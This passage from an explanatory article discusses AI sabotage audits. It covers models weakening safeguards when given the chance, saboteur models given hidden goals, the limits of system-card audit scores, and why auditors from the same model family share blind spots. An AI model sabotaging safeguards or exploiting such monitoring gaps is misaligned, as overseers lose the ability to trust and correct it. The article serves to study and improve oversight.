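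Lindner and colleagues found more generally that making the simulations realistic and removing nudges to misbehave tended to bring sabotage rates close to zero. They attribute many cases of sabotage to "overeagerness", which includes excessive role-playing and pursuing the goal too hard. On that view, the lower rates are a better guide to normal use. But someone replying on the team's behalf, in the discussion below the summary, argues that a model this sensitive to trigger phrases is effectively misaligned, because people will not manage to avoid them all. A near-zero rate in clean simulations is therefore good evidence about deployments without the triggers, but only weak evidence about other deployments.

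The same team also built tests from real internal code that give a model an opportunity to weaken a safeguard while doing its task. They write that taking the opportunity unprompted is strong evidence of misalignment, while not taking it is weaker evidence of alignment, since a misaligned model might not notice the opportunity or might wait for a better one. To simulate misaligned models, the team gave some models a hidden goal in the prompt, which works as a planted flaw. If a test doesn't catch these models, finding nothing in ordinary models is little evidence that they are aligned.

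### What a system card supports

Developers publish some audit results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. In the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic calls it the company's "most aligned model to date on our automated behavioral audit" and reports that it scored better than Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 on a variety of measures.

The judge scored Opus 5 better than the three earlier models on the behaviours and scenarios the audit covered. If the audit used the same scenarios and the same judge for all four models, the better score is evidence of progress on those behaviours.

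It does not support the claim that Opus 5 has no serious problem. The best of four models may still have a flaw that all four share, and a flaw that appears in very few conversations might not change the scores. Treutlein and colleagues say the absolute values of their own audit scores are not meaningful, because they depend on an arbitrary and adversarial mix of prompts. A low sabotage score therefore can't be converted into a rate of sabotage in ordinary use.

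The saboteur test from January also does not establish how sensitive the July audit was. Its targets were versions of Sonnet 4.5, an older model, and its good result depended on a person reading transcripts. To support an absolute claim, a card would need to report how often the same procedure caught planted flaws of each kind in a model of similar ability.

### Auditors built on the same model family

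An auditor built in the same way as its target may overlook the target's flaws. If both learned from similar data that a certain shortcut is acceptable, the target may take the shortcut and the auditor may see nothing wrong with it. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises this objection to Anthropic's card because the model's evaluators came largely from its own family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The critique adds that this shows only that some of the card's verdicts are more confident than the methods justify, not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

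Ghanem and Al-Bander address this concern with a protocol that grades an audit's independence on a scale of 0 to 3 for each of three questions: who controls the auditor, which components it shares with the target, and who could have altered the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three. An auditor appointed by a regulator would still get a 0 if it ran on the target's own model.

For shared components, they borrow a model from reliability engineering. Suppose the target overlooks a share p of faults in its own work, the auditor also overlooks a share p, and the correlation between their misses is ρ. The chance that both miss a fault is

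p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

If p is 10%, both miss 1% of faults when their misses are independent and 10% when they are perfectly correlated. In the second case, the auditor catches nothing that the target missed. Ghanem and Al-Bander then assume what share of an auditor's misses have a cause in common with the target's, and calculate how many of the target's missed faults the auditor would catch:

| What the auditor shares with the target | Assumed share of misses with a common cause | Missed faults it would catch |
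|---|---|---|
| Model version, tools and safeguards | 90% | 9.9% |
| Tools, safeguards or hosting, but not the model version | 70% | 29.0% |
| At most a cloud provider | 46% | 50.9% |
| No learned component, with fixed program checks added | 5% | 85.9% |

The figures in the last two columns were not measured in any audit. Only the 46% is based on data about AI judges. It comes from a study in which nine judges from seven model families, scoring text rather than auditing, provided about as much information as two independent judges. The protocol's most striking figure is its estimate that an internal team using a second agent from the target's own family would find and report 5.9% of the faults that its records could reveal. This estimate assumes the team reports only 60% of what the agent catches. Other plausible assumptions give figures from 2.0% to 15.7%, and Ghanem and Al-Bander warn against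 quoting such figures as expected detection rates.

The model is more useful for reasoning about adding auditors. If some faults are invisible to a whole model family, a tenth auditor from that family will miss them too, and ten no-finding reports will look like strong agreement. The number of such faults is unknown. The correlation between pairs of auditors gives only an upper limit, since some of it could come from faults that are hard for auditors from any family.

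Tests with planted flaws can easily miss this problem, because the flaw is only in the target. Treutlein and colleagues measured sabotage in their models before the blind audit, and their judge was the same Sonnet 4.5 variant they had trained the saboteurs from. It detected blatant sabotage in the saboteurs and none in the benign models, so an auditor can catch a fault planted in a copy of itself. But the judge had never been trained to sabotage anything, so the result doesn't show whether it would catch faults that it and the target both inherited. AuditBench's main results don't fill this gap, because they come from a Claude model auditing Llama models.

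A better test would use faults that the target's family makes on its own, confirmed by people or fixed programs. Auditors from the same family and other families would examine the same cases, and testers would count the faults each one missed. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose a similar study with planted faults. They recommend panels of at least three same-family auditors, because pairs can't separate faults that the whole family consistently misses from faults that are merely hard. They also ask for each auditor's false-alarm rate.
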